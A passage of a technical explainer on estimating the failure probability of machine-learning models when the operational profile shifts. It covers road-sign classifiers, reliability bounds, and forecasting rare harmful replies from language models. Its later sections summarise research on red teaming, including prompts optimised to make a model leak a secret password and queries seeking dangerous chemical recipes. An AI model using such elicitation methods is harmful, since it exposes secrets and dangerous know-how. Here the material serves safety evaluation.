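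$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (y_i - g_i)$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the second model disagrees with the first, and $y_i$ is 1 if a person finds that the first model is wrong. Suppose a second sign reader disagrees with the developers' classifier on 3% of all live images. In 500 images that people have labelled, the classifier made 11 errors but the second reader disagreed with it 15 times. The correction is −4/500, so the estimate is 0.030 − 0.008 = 0.022. A poor second model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

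The full method also chooses which inputs people should label and adjusts the size of the correction. In tests with up to 500 labels, repeated 1,000 times, it usually had smaller errors than random sampling or older methods. Its confidence intervals also reached their intended coverage with fewer labels. On both image datasets, random sampling did better than the older method that favours likely errors without using the second model. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think the model used to predict where errors would occur was inaccurate on those datasets.

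An online platform has used similar sampling in production. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates what share of the content people view breaks the platform's rules. The number of views works like an operational profile, because posts with more views count for more. Over a year of daily runs, selecting posts by both views and a model's risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as selecting by views alone. A language model supplies labels, so its mistakes can still bias the estimate.

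All these corrections depend on knowing each input's probability of being selected. Many companies already have labelled live inputs that they chose for retraining, often because the model was unsure about them. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that an error rate calculated directly from these labels makes the model look worse than it is. Companies can correct the figure later only if they recorded the selection probabilities. The paper recommends setting aside part of the budget for a separate random sample. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) instead uses the distribution of all the unlabelled recordings to reweight the few labelled ones.

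### Predicting accuracy without live labels

Labels are sometimes too expensive or arrive too late, so researchers have also tried to predict accuracy from unlabelled inputs. Importance weighting does this with old labelled examples. Other methods use the model's confidence, its agreement with other models, or automatic checks on its answers.

A confidence-based method averages the model's estimated chance of error over the live inputs. If the road-sign classifier's estimated error rates are correct for clear weather, rain and snow, the average over the new fleet's images will be 0.0221. But the estimates have to be accurate in each region, and most calibration tests don't show that. Suppose the estimated error rate is 5% in snow, where the true rate is 20%, and slightly too high elsewhere, so that the average on the training mixture is exactly right. The method would then predict a failure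 probability of about 0.008 for the snowier fleet, well under half the true value. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro mention a 2024 method by Białek and colleagues that combines calibrated scores with density ratios, which should reduce this problem under covariate shift.

Agreement between models can also indicate accuracy. When two classifiers give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 4% of live inputs, their error rates add up to at least 4%, so at least one of them errs on 2% or more. This lower limit holds under any kind of shift. Disagreement gives no upper limit, because the models may make the same mistakes on the other 96%, especially if they learned from the same data. To predict the actual error rate, developers have to assume that accuracy and agreement stay related in a known way. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) mentions such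 relations as one signal that unlabelled data can provide.

Guerriero (2022), in *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers*, studied automatic checks that label each of a model's live answers as probably right or probably wrong. One of his methods checks answers against rules derived from the inputs, the training data and the model. These checks run continuously and cost little, but unexpected biases can make their accuracy estimates drift from the true value. In his experiments, having people label samples cost more but gave estimates closer to the true accuracy.

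No method of this kind can detect a pure concept shift, such as the earlier change from miles to kilometres per hour. Suppose a sign reader has a failure probability on speed limits of $\lambda_A = 0.01$ in one country and $\lambda_B = 0.99$ in a second, where the signs look identical but use the other unit. A method that uses only unlabelled live inputs will produce the same estimate $\hat\lambda$ in both, and

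$$|\hat\lambda - \lambda_A| + |\hat\lambda - \lambda_B| \ge |\lambda_A - \lambda_B| = 0.98$$

The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.49 in one of the two countries. More unlabelled images or a better algorithm would not help, because the missing information is in the labels.

Guerriero proposes using both sources of evidence in a cycle, with automatic checks running all the time and people periodically labelling a sample of live inputs to correct the estimate and supply new training data. The sample can be small if the failure is severe. Ten labelled speed-limit signs from the second country would almost certainly be enough to show that the sign reader doesn't work there.

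## What can be claimed if the future profile stays uncertain?

Developers can study the inputs a deployed model has received so far, but future inputs may differ, and a model awaiting its first release has no live inputs to study. An assessor can still claim that the probability of failure stays below some limit for every profile in a stated range. A wider range is more likely to include the actual future profile, but it raises the limit.

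### What 5,000 passed tests support

A system that fails on a share $q$ of test demands has a probability of $(1-q)^N$ of passing $N$ independent tests. For the 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B and a failure probability of 0.001, this is

$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.0067$$

A system with a failure probability of at least 0.001 would have less than a 0.7% chance of passing all the tests. If a system does pass them all, the assessor can claim with about 99.3% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.001.

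The profile enters through $q$, the failure probability on the test inputs. If $w_i$ is the share of tests in region $i$ and $f_i$ is the failure probability there, then $q = \sum_i w_i f_i$. Suppose a system always fails in one region and never elsewhere, and that region supplies one test in 10,000. The system then has a 61% chance of passing all 5,000 tests. But if the region makes up 1% of demands in operation, the true failure probability is 0.01, ten times the claimed limit.

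The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how assessors can do without that assumption by building their doubts about it into a conservative calculation.

### A bound for a different live profile

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a record without failures supports when the live profile differs from the test profile. Suppose a system passes all $n_i$ tests in each region $i$, and let $w_i'$ be the region's live weight. With confidence $1-\alpha$,

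$$\lambda_{\text{live}} \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \max_i \frac{w_i'}{n_i}$$

To derive this, they consider every set of region failure rates that would give the system at least a probability $\alpha$ of passing all the tests:

$$\prod_i (1-f_i)^{n_i} \ge \alpha$$

Among these sets, they look for the one with the highest live failure probability, $\sum_i w_i' f_i$. Since $(1-f_i)^{n_i}$ is never larger than $e^{-n_i f_i}$, every such set also satisfies

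$$\sum_i n_i f_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Raising the failure rate in region $i$ by one unit uses $n_i$ of a fixed allowance and adds $w_i'$ to the failure probability. The worst case therefore uses the whole allowance in the region with the largest $w_i'/n_i$, which gives the bound.

The result requires independent tests, non-overlapping regions and no test failures. The tests within each region must resemble the live inputs there, so that the region's failure rate is the same in testing and in use. Every region with a positive live weight needs at least one test. If the worst region has fewer than about five tests, the bound at 99% confidence still holds but may be higher than necessary.

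When the live and test profiles match, the bound is $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$, almost the same as the ordinary result. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of live weight to test share in any region. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, a system passes 3,000 tests in five regions, and then inputs from region 3 become more common and inputs from region 5 less common.

| Region | Tests passed | Share of tests | Live weight | Live weight ÷ share of tests |
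|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

When the profiles match, the 95% bound is 0.001. With the new live weights, it rises 51-fold to 0.0509. Solving numerically without the exponential approximation gives 0.0401, so the simple formula overstates the bound by 27%. Most of the increase is real, because six passed tests provide little evidence about a region that now receives a tenth of all demands.

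Bishop and Povyakalo also show that an earlier formula by Ehrenberger can be unsafe. It uses the average of $w_i'/n_i$, weighted by the live profile, where theirs uses the maximum. In this example it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the numerical solution. (They print 0.00207, which appears to leave out the factor $\ln(1/\alpha)$.)

### Buying protection with extra tests

Testers who don't know the live weights can run more tests in the regions where a higher weight than expected would raise the bound most. In the example, 300 extra tests in region 3 lower the bound from 0.0509 to about 0.0023, even if the additional 0.1 of weight goes to whichever region is now worst. With 300 extra tests in each of the five regions, the original bound of 0.001 holds as long as no region's live weight exceeds its original share of tests by more than 0.1.

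Small increases take fewer tests to cover. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of five tests per region, which adds at most 250 tests to a plan of 4,600 if 50 regions are very rare. But in a plan of that size, five tests keep the bound valid only while the region's live weight stays below about 0.0011. This minimum would not have helped in the five-region example, where region 3 already had six tests.

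If testers know nothing about the profile, they need a full set of tests for every region. For 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, they need about 4,600 tests without a failure in each region, or 13,800 in total if the regions are three kinds of weather. The claim then holds for any mixture of the three, provided the tests represent the conditions within each. Bishop similarly predicted in 2002 that a "fair" test profile could in principle make his reliability bound relatively insensitive to changes in use.

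### A bound for models that sometimes fail

The road-sign classifier makes errors, so its developers cannot use a bound for systems that pass every test. A simpler argument needs no such record. If no region's live weight is more than $k$ times its test weight, then

$$\lambda_{\text{live}} = \sum_i w_i' f_i \le k \sum_i w_i f_i = k\,\lambda_{\text{test}}$$

For the snowier fleet, snow's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so $k$ is 10. The bound is 10 × 0.00415 = 0.0415, compared with the true value of 0.0221.

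The developers can calculate a tighter bound because they know each region's failure rate. The live weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all grow tenfold. The worst profile within the limit has 10% snow and 90% rain, which gives a failure probability of 0.0245. This is also the average failure rate over the hardest tenth of the test distribution, which contains all the snow images and some of the rain. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses the same equivalence between a model's average loss on its worst subpopulation of a given size and its worst average loss over all distributions with a limited probability ratio.

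The lower figure assumes that only the mix of weather changes. If the mix of images within each kind of weather can change too, the images that the classifier misreads could become ten times as common, and the failure probability would be 0.0415. The simple bound therefore covers more kinds of change, provided no individual input becomes more than ten times as common and the correct labels stay the same.

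### Treating the weights as uncertain quantities

Bounds give the same importance to every profile in the range, even if some are much less likely than others. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, instead describe the weights with a probability distribution. They use a Dirichlet distribution, which covers sets of weights that add up to 1. Its parameters $a_1, \dots, a_m$ behave like counts of inputs already seen. If their total is $A$, the mean and variance of region $i$'s weight are

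$$\mathbb{E}[w_i'] = \frac{a_i}{A}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[w_i'] = \frac{a_i(A-a_i)}{A^2(A+1)}$$

When live inputs arrive, the assessor adds the number that fall in each region to that region's parameter. A similar rule updates the failure rates from the numbers of passes and failures.

For example, the road-sign developers might set the parameters to 60 for clear weather, 30 for rain and 10 for snow. Snow then has an expected weight of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the failure rates are known exactly, the expected failure probability is 0.0221, the same as with fixed weights, because a weighted sum's expected value depends only on the average of each weight. But the developers can now calculate the chance that the failure probability exceeds 0.03, which is about one in ten. If 400 live signs then include 260 in clear weather, 120 in rain and 20 in snow, the expected weight of snow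 falls to 0.06 and the expected failure probability to 0.0141.

This answer depends on the total of 100, which represents how much the developers trust their forecast. A Dirichlet distribution has only one such total for all the regions, so it cannot describe developers who know the ratio of clear weather to rain precisely but have little idea how much it will snow.

Pietrantuono and colleagues tested the method on five web services that process text. They ran 500 tests on each with equal weights, changed each weight at random by up to 0.3, and then sent 2,500 requests with the new weights. The average error in the estimated failure probability fell from 0.0243 after testing to 0.0051 after the requests. However, they also observed which requests failed. Dividing the number of failures by 2,500 should give an average error of about 0.0054, so the experiment shows the value of live results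 more than the value of the distribution.

The method helped more when the profile changed partway through. A version that chose how much request history to keep reduced the average error from 0.0285 to 0.0049 after a moderate change, and from 0.054 to 0.0185 after a larger one.

### The worst case within a set distance

A distributionally robust estimate is the highest failure probability over all profiles within a chosen distance of a starting profile. With total variation distance, at most $\delta$ of the probability can move. The worst case for the road-sign classifier moves it from clear weather to snow, so a distance of 0.1 from the training weights gives

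$$0.00415 + 0.1 \times (0.2 - 0.001) = 0.02405$$

This is only 9% above the fleet's true value of 0.0221, but it uses the fleet's actual distance of 0.1, which the developers would not know in advance. The next table shows how the limit changes with the distance they assume.

| Assumption about the live profile | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| At most 0.1 of the probability moves between kinds of weather | 0.02405 |
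| No kind of weather becomes more than 10 times as common | 0.0245 |
| No image becomes more than 10 times as common | 0.0415 |
| At most 0.1 of the probability moves between images | 0.104 |
| Any mixture of the three kinds of weather | 0.2 |

If the distance of 0.1 applies to images, the limit is more than four times as high, because all of that probability could move to images the classifier misclassifies.

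Researchers often use another family of measures, f-divergences, which depend on the ratios between new and old probabilities. One of them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i w_i' \ln(w_i'/w_i)$. For the snowier fleet it is 0.148, and the worst mixture of weather within that divergence has a failure probability of about 0.0223. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if any live inputs fall in a region with no training data. Setting a limit on it therefore means assuming, without evidence, that unseen conditions such as thick fog won't occur.

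*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) applies f-divergences to cases where many clients, such as hospitals, hold the data. It gives more weight to the clients on which the model does worst, up to a chosen divergence, and accounts for having sampled only some of the possible clients. The guarantee still covers only mixtures of clients within that divergence.

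### Who chooses the range, and on what evidence?

A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to choose a narrow range, since this lowers the limit it can advertise. Customers and regulators can judge the choice more easily if the company describes it using conditions they recognise. Few fleet managers could say whether a divergence of 0.148 is plausible, but many could check whether more than 15% of the signs their drivers pass will be in snow.

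In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) define the range of possible changes by having an expert specify which process may change and by how much, while the rest of the distribution stays fixed. In their main example, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test, and the expert limits how much the odds of testing sick or healthy patients can change. Without such limits, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A search for the worst 20% subpopulation can produce the same absurd policy.

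This approach makes the assumptions easier to discuss, but somebody still has to set the limits. Past changes are probably the best evidence for where to set them. Chatterji and colleagues measured ChatGPT topic shares a year apart, and the two sets of shares differ by a total variation distance of about 0.19, even with all the smaller topics combined into one. A developer who had assumed a maximum distance of 0.1 would have been wrong within a year. A ratio limit would have needed a $k$ of at least 3.5 to cover the growth in image and other media requests over the same period. Developers should also allow extra room for new features and new groups of customers.

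The worst profile also depends on how the assessor measures harm. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) found that the worst cases for ordinary prediction error can differ from the worst cases for decisions about allocating limited resources. If misreading a stop sign is much more dangerous than misreading a parking sign, an assessor who counts all misread signs equally could pick the wrong profile as the worst.

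A bound is too loose when it cannot affect a decision. Suppose the fleet's operator accepts one misread sign in 40, a failure probability of 0.025. The limits of 0.02405 and 0.0245 would justify using the classifier, if the operator accepts the assumptions behind them. The limit of 0.0415 would not, but it would not show that the classifier is unacceptable either, because the true failure probability could be much lower. More failure-free tests can tighten Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. To lower the limit for the road-sign classifier, the developers would have to justify a narrower range or reduce the failure rate in snow.

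### One best guess or a guarantee?

Supporters of a best guess can argue that caution has drawbacks. Pietrantuono and colleagues write that accurate assessment typically needs less testing than conservative assessment to show that a system meets a target, and that a worst case over candidate profiles depends crucially on whether the candidates are right. A company that equips hundreds of different fleets may also care more about its average failure rate than about the worst fleet's.

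A best guess needs a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other plausible weights. Pietrantuono and colleagues review earlier studies, including Musa's, of how much errors in the profile matter, and find that their results conflict. This would be expected, since the effect of such errors depends on how much failure rates differ between regions.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* gives an example with two older models. GPT-4o answered about 91% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 55% of a set of reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% and 84%. If the share of reading questions rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's failure probability rises from about 13% to 41%, while Sonnet 4.5's rises only from about 11% to 15%. GPT-4o is the better choice only if reading questions make up less than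 about 3% of use, so a customer who chose Sonnet 4.5 for its better worst case would give up at most one percentage point of reliability.

More accurate weights don't always improve an estimate noticeably. The same paper simulated a system with a known profile and estimated its reliability from samples of two sizes. With the smaller sample, the error was 0.0078 using the correct weights and 0.0120 using weights up to 20% off. With the larger sample, the correct weights gave the higher error, 0.0068 compared with 0.0027. These differences are small enough that chance in the test results could explain them.

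A guarantee makes more sense when one failure could be catastrophic and the operator cannot rely on good results elsewhere to make up for it. The operator of a nuclear plant needs to know that the plant's protection system is adequate, even if the plant faces an unusual mix of emergencies. A guarantee also depends on judgement, since it covers only the profiles in the chosen range. But that range can be set by a limit, which is often easier to defend than an exact figure. The road-sign developers may be unable to show that snow will make up 10% of signs, but they may have good evidence that it won't exceed 15%. If snow stays within that limit, the failure probability is at most 0.034 for any mixture of clear weather and rain.

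Developers can also start from the failure probability that users will accept and calculate which profiles meet it. If users accept one misread sign in 40, the road-sign classifier is good enough as long as no more than 10% of signs are encountered in snow, whatever the mixture of clear weather and rain. A fleet manager can compare this 10% limit with local weather records before buying the system, and can restrict driving in snow if a winter is snowier than expected.

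## Does an operational profile help when attackers choose the inputs?

Attackers look for inputs on which a model fails and send more of them, whereas snow falls whether or not a classifier can read signs in it. An operational profile still describes ordinary users' inputs, so it can show how often those users will see a failure, but it is little help in predicting what an attacker can achieve.

### How attackers change the weights

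Suppose attackers choose a share $a$ of a model's live inputs, and the model fails on a share $f_a$ of those. If its failure probability on all other inputs is $\lambda_0$, the total is

$$\lambda = (1-a)\,\lambda_0 + a f_a$$

For a fleet whose ordinary inputs match the road-sign training data, $\lambda_0$ is 0.00415. Someone could alter signs along the fleet's routes to look partly covered in snow. If the alterations are random, the classifier might misread a fifth of the altered signs, as it does with real snow. But an attacker can try many alterations and keep only those that make the classifier misread the sign.

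| Attackers' share of inputs | Failure rate on those inputs | Failure probability | Attackers' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0.00415 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.0061 | 33% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0141 | 71% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.0539 | 93% |

If their alterations always make the model fail, attackers cause half of all failures once they control about one input in 240. Attackers deliberately make inputs that cause failures more common in deployment than in the training data. This makes the covariance between importance weights and failure rates positive, so a failure rate estimated from training data will be too low.

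Repairs help less than the developers might expect. Suppose they retrain the classifier and cut its failure rate in snow from 0.2 to 0.001. Its failure probability on ordinary inputs falls by almost half, to 0.00216. The attacker then switches to signs that look wet, finds some that the classifier always misreads, and again supplies 1% of the inputs. The overall failure probability is then 0.0121, only 14% lower than before the repair.

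The repair does increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $f$, the first success takes $1/f$ attempts on average, which is 5 in snow before the repair and 200 in rain after it. The region's weight does not affect this number, because the attacker chooses the region.

Updating the profile from live inputs doesn't solve the problem. Logs from the first attack would contain a surge of snow-like signs, but once the developers had fixed that weakness, those logs would be a poor guide to the next attack. Zhao and colleagues leave malicious inputs out of their work on operational testing because attackers' behaviour is hard to predict with a distribution over inputs.

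### The case for testing likely failures

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model gets right. It can arise without an attacker, for instance from noise in a camera. Zhao and colleagues define operational adversarial examples as those with a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. This is stricter than requiring them to be realistic. A photograph of a road sign during a total solar eclipse is realistic but would not qualify, because hardly any driver will encounter that scene.

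They argue that developers have a limited testing budget and waste it by looking for failures that users will almost never see. The weighted sum supports this. If a classifier always fails on a kind of input that makes up one in a million inputs, fixing that fault lowers the failure probability by 0.000001. Halving the road-sign classifier's failure rate in rain would lower it by 0.000725, which is 725 times as much.

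Dong and colleagues make a related argument against worst-case measures of robustness, which depend on whether any failure exists within a given distance of an input. They write that a model will very rarely be free of such failures everywhere, and that practical applications can tolerate some risk. Knowing the proportion of nearby inputs that fail is then more useful than knowing that at least one does.

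Drawing tests purely from the profile finds few failures, so Zhao and colleagues proposed searching for errors near likely inputs. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built and tested such a method in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*. The method starts from images that are common in the training data and near which the classifier seems weak, then searches around each one for small changes that cause an error but are hard for a person to notice.

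They retrained classifiers on the failures they found, then tested them on new inputs that were close to likely ones and that the original classifiers had all got wrong. The table shows results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for their method and for a standard attack that ignores how likely an input is.

| Failures used in retraining | New failures corrected: standard attack | New failures corrected: likely failures | Test accuracy: standard attack | Test accuracy: likely failures |
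|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.4% | 51.2% | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| 5,000 | 72.9% | 86.9% | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| 50,000 | 70.1% | 91.3% | 63.8% | 80.6% |

On handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues' method had its largest advantage over the standard attack when there were few examples. With 500 failures, it corrected 89.7% of the new failures, compared with 46.3% for the standard attack. The comparison favours their method because the new failures were of the kind it looks for. The comparison also relies on the proxy assumption, since they take the training data as representative of future inputs.

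The table also shows why developers need an operational profile to decide how much to retrain. Test accuracy on SVHN fell from 94.9% to 80.6% after retraining on 50,000 likely failures, so the error rate on ordinary photographs nearly quadrupled. On these figures, that retraining reduces total errors only if more than about 13.5% of the images the deployed model receives are of the kind it used to misclassify. For retraining on 500 likely failures, the threshold is about 2%.

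### Why rarity does not stop an attacker

Security researchers reply that a failure's rarity in past data shows only that few people have had a reason to trigger it. A fault that would appear once in 5,000 years of ordinary use can appear as soon as someone learns how to trigger it. If that person publishes the method, many others can use it too. The calculation that made the one-in-a-million fault look unimportant assumed that it would stay that rare.

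Supporters of the profile can answer that attackers have limited resources and little to gain from attacking many products. This matters when failures are about equally harmful and the total harm is the main concern, as with a spam filter. If a company can keep attackers' share of the inputs below 1%, they can raise the failure probability by at most 0.01, a worst-case bound of the kind described in the previous section. The argument is much weaker when a single success does serious harm, such as when a chatbot gives someone working instructions for a weapon. The company then needs to know whether anyone can succeed, which a low average failure rate doesn't show.

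### Rare failures among billions of inputs

Even without a skilled attacker, failures too rare for deployment simulation to detect can happen often when a model receives billions of inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that normally gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability is informative even when no harmful answer appears in the test, because a query with a 1 in 1,000 chance is closer to causing a failure than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

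They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums and minimums, suggests that for the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are now the constants of a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

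Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or 0.75 times its earlier value. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75 again. At one query in 100,000, $-\ln p$ is therefore about 3.89 and the elicitation probability is about 0.02. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect the worst to produce the harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

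A harmful answer can also become likely over many queries, even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance, at least one harmful answer is more likely than not.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Anthropic models, using generated queries that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 86% when they used 900 test queries to forecast for 90,000 deployment queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

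The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular text or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other harmful answers.

The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues call their simulated attackers "non-adaptive" because they don't learn from the model's replies. The method's forecasts could cover many people trying similar requests, but not someone who studies the refusals and changes approach. The researchers acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and they leave shifts in the query distribution to later work.

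### Later tests of the forecasts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecasts can fail even without a shift. They used WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts from the same collection.

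One cause is a rare kind of input that the test misses. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this with a game in which prompts are meant to make a model reveal a secret password. Prompts optimised to break the model made up 0.32% of each collection, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The line then described only the weaker prompts. When they also limited the test to the mildest family of prompts, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

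They also prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close, by measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still differ enormously in their worst cases once the number of inputs is large enough. A kind of input that occurs once in a billion inputs hardly affects the divergence but may cause the worst failure among ten billion. A profile accurate enough to estimate the average failure rate may therefore be useless for forecasting the worst outcome.

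Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The training also worked when test and deployment prompts differed, but it needed examples of the deployment prompts, which developers don't have for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

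*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) directly estimates the probability of rare failures for one query at a time, by sampling replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them. This could reduce the compute needed to measure elicitation probabilities, but it doesn't show how often people will send each query.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define a distribution of artificial prompts and approach the most severe behaviour in stages, like the method for images described earlier. They needed as few as 200 queries to estimate how often a model produces extremely long replies. The estimates varied a lot with the choice of prompt distribution, and they warn that these estimates do not measure how common the behaviour is in deployment. The estimates are more useful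 for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

### Which claims need a profile?

An operational profile is necessary for claims about how often something will happen, such as that a fleet will misread fewer than one sign in 200, or that repairing one fault will help users more than repairing another. Forecasting the worst outcome among billions of ordinary queries also requires a profile, as well as a separate search for kinds of input that the test may have missed.

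A claim that nobody can make a model do something needs worst-case testing, in which testers search for failures as an attacker would. For language models, this is often called red teaming. Red teaming finds failures without showing how probable they are, as Eshra and colleagues point out. But if a single successful attack would be unacceptable, finding one is enough to reject the claim.

An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, because another method may succeed. Huang and colleagues attacked SVHN classifiers that had been trained to resist attacks. A standard attack found a nearby failure for 51% of its starting images, while their own method did so for 96%, partly because it chose more vulnerable images to start from. Testers should report which methods they used, how long they searched and what access they had to the model, because their result mainly covers attackers with similar means.

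Many products need both kinds of evidence. In the formula for $\lambda$ at the start of this section, the profile helps estimate $\lambda_0$, worst-case testing shows how high $f_a$ can be, and monitoring after release can help estimate $a$. If attackers supply 1% of the road-sign classifier's inputs and always succeed, halving their success rate would lower the failure probability by 0.005, which is more than eliminating every failure on ordinary inputs would.
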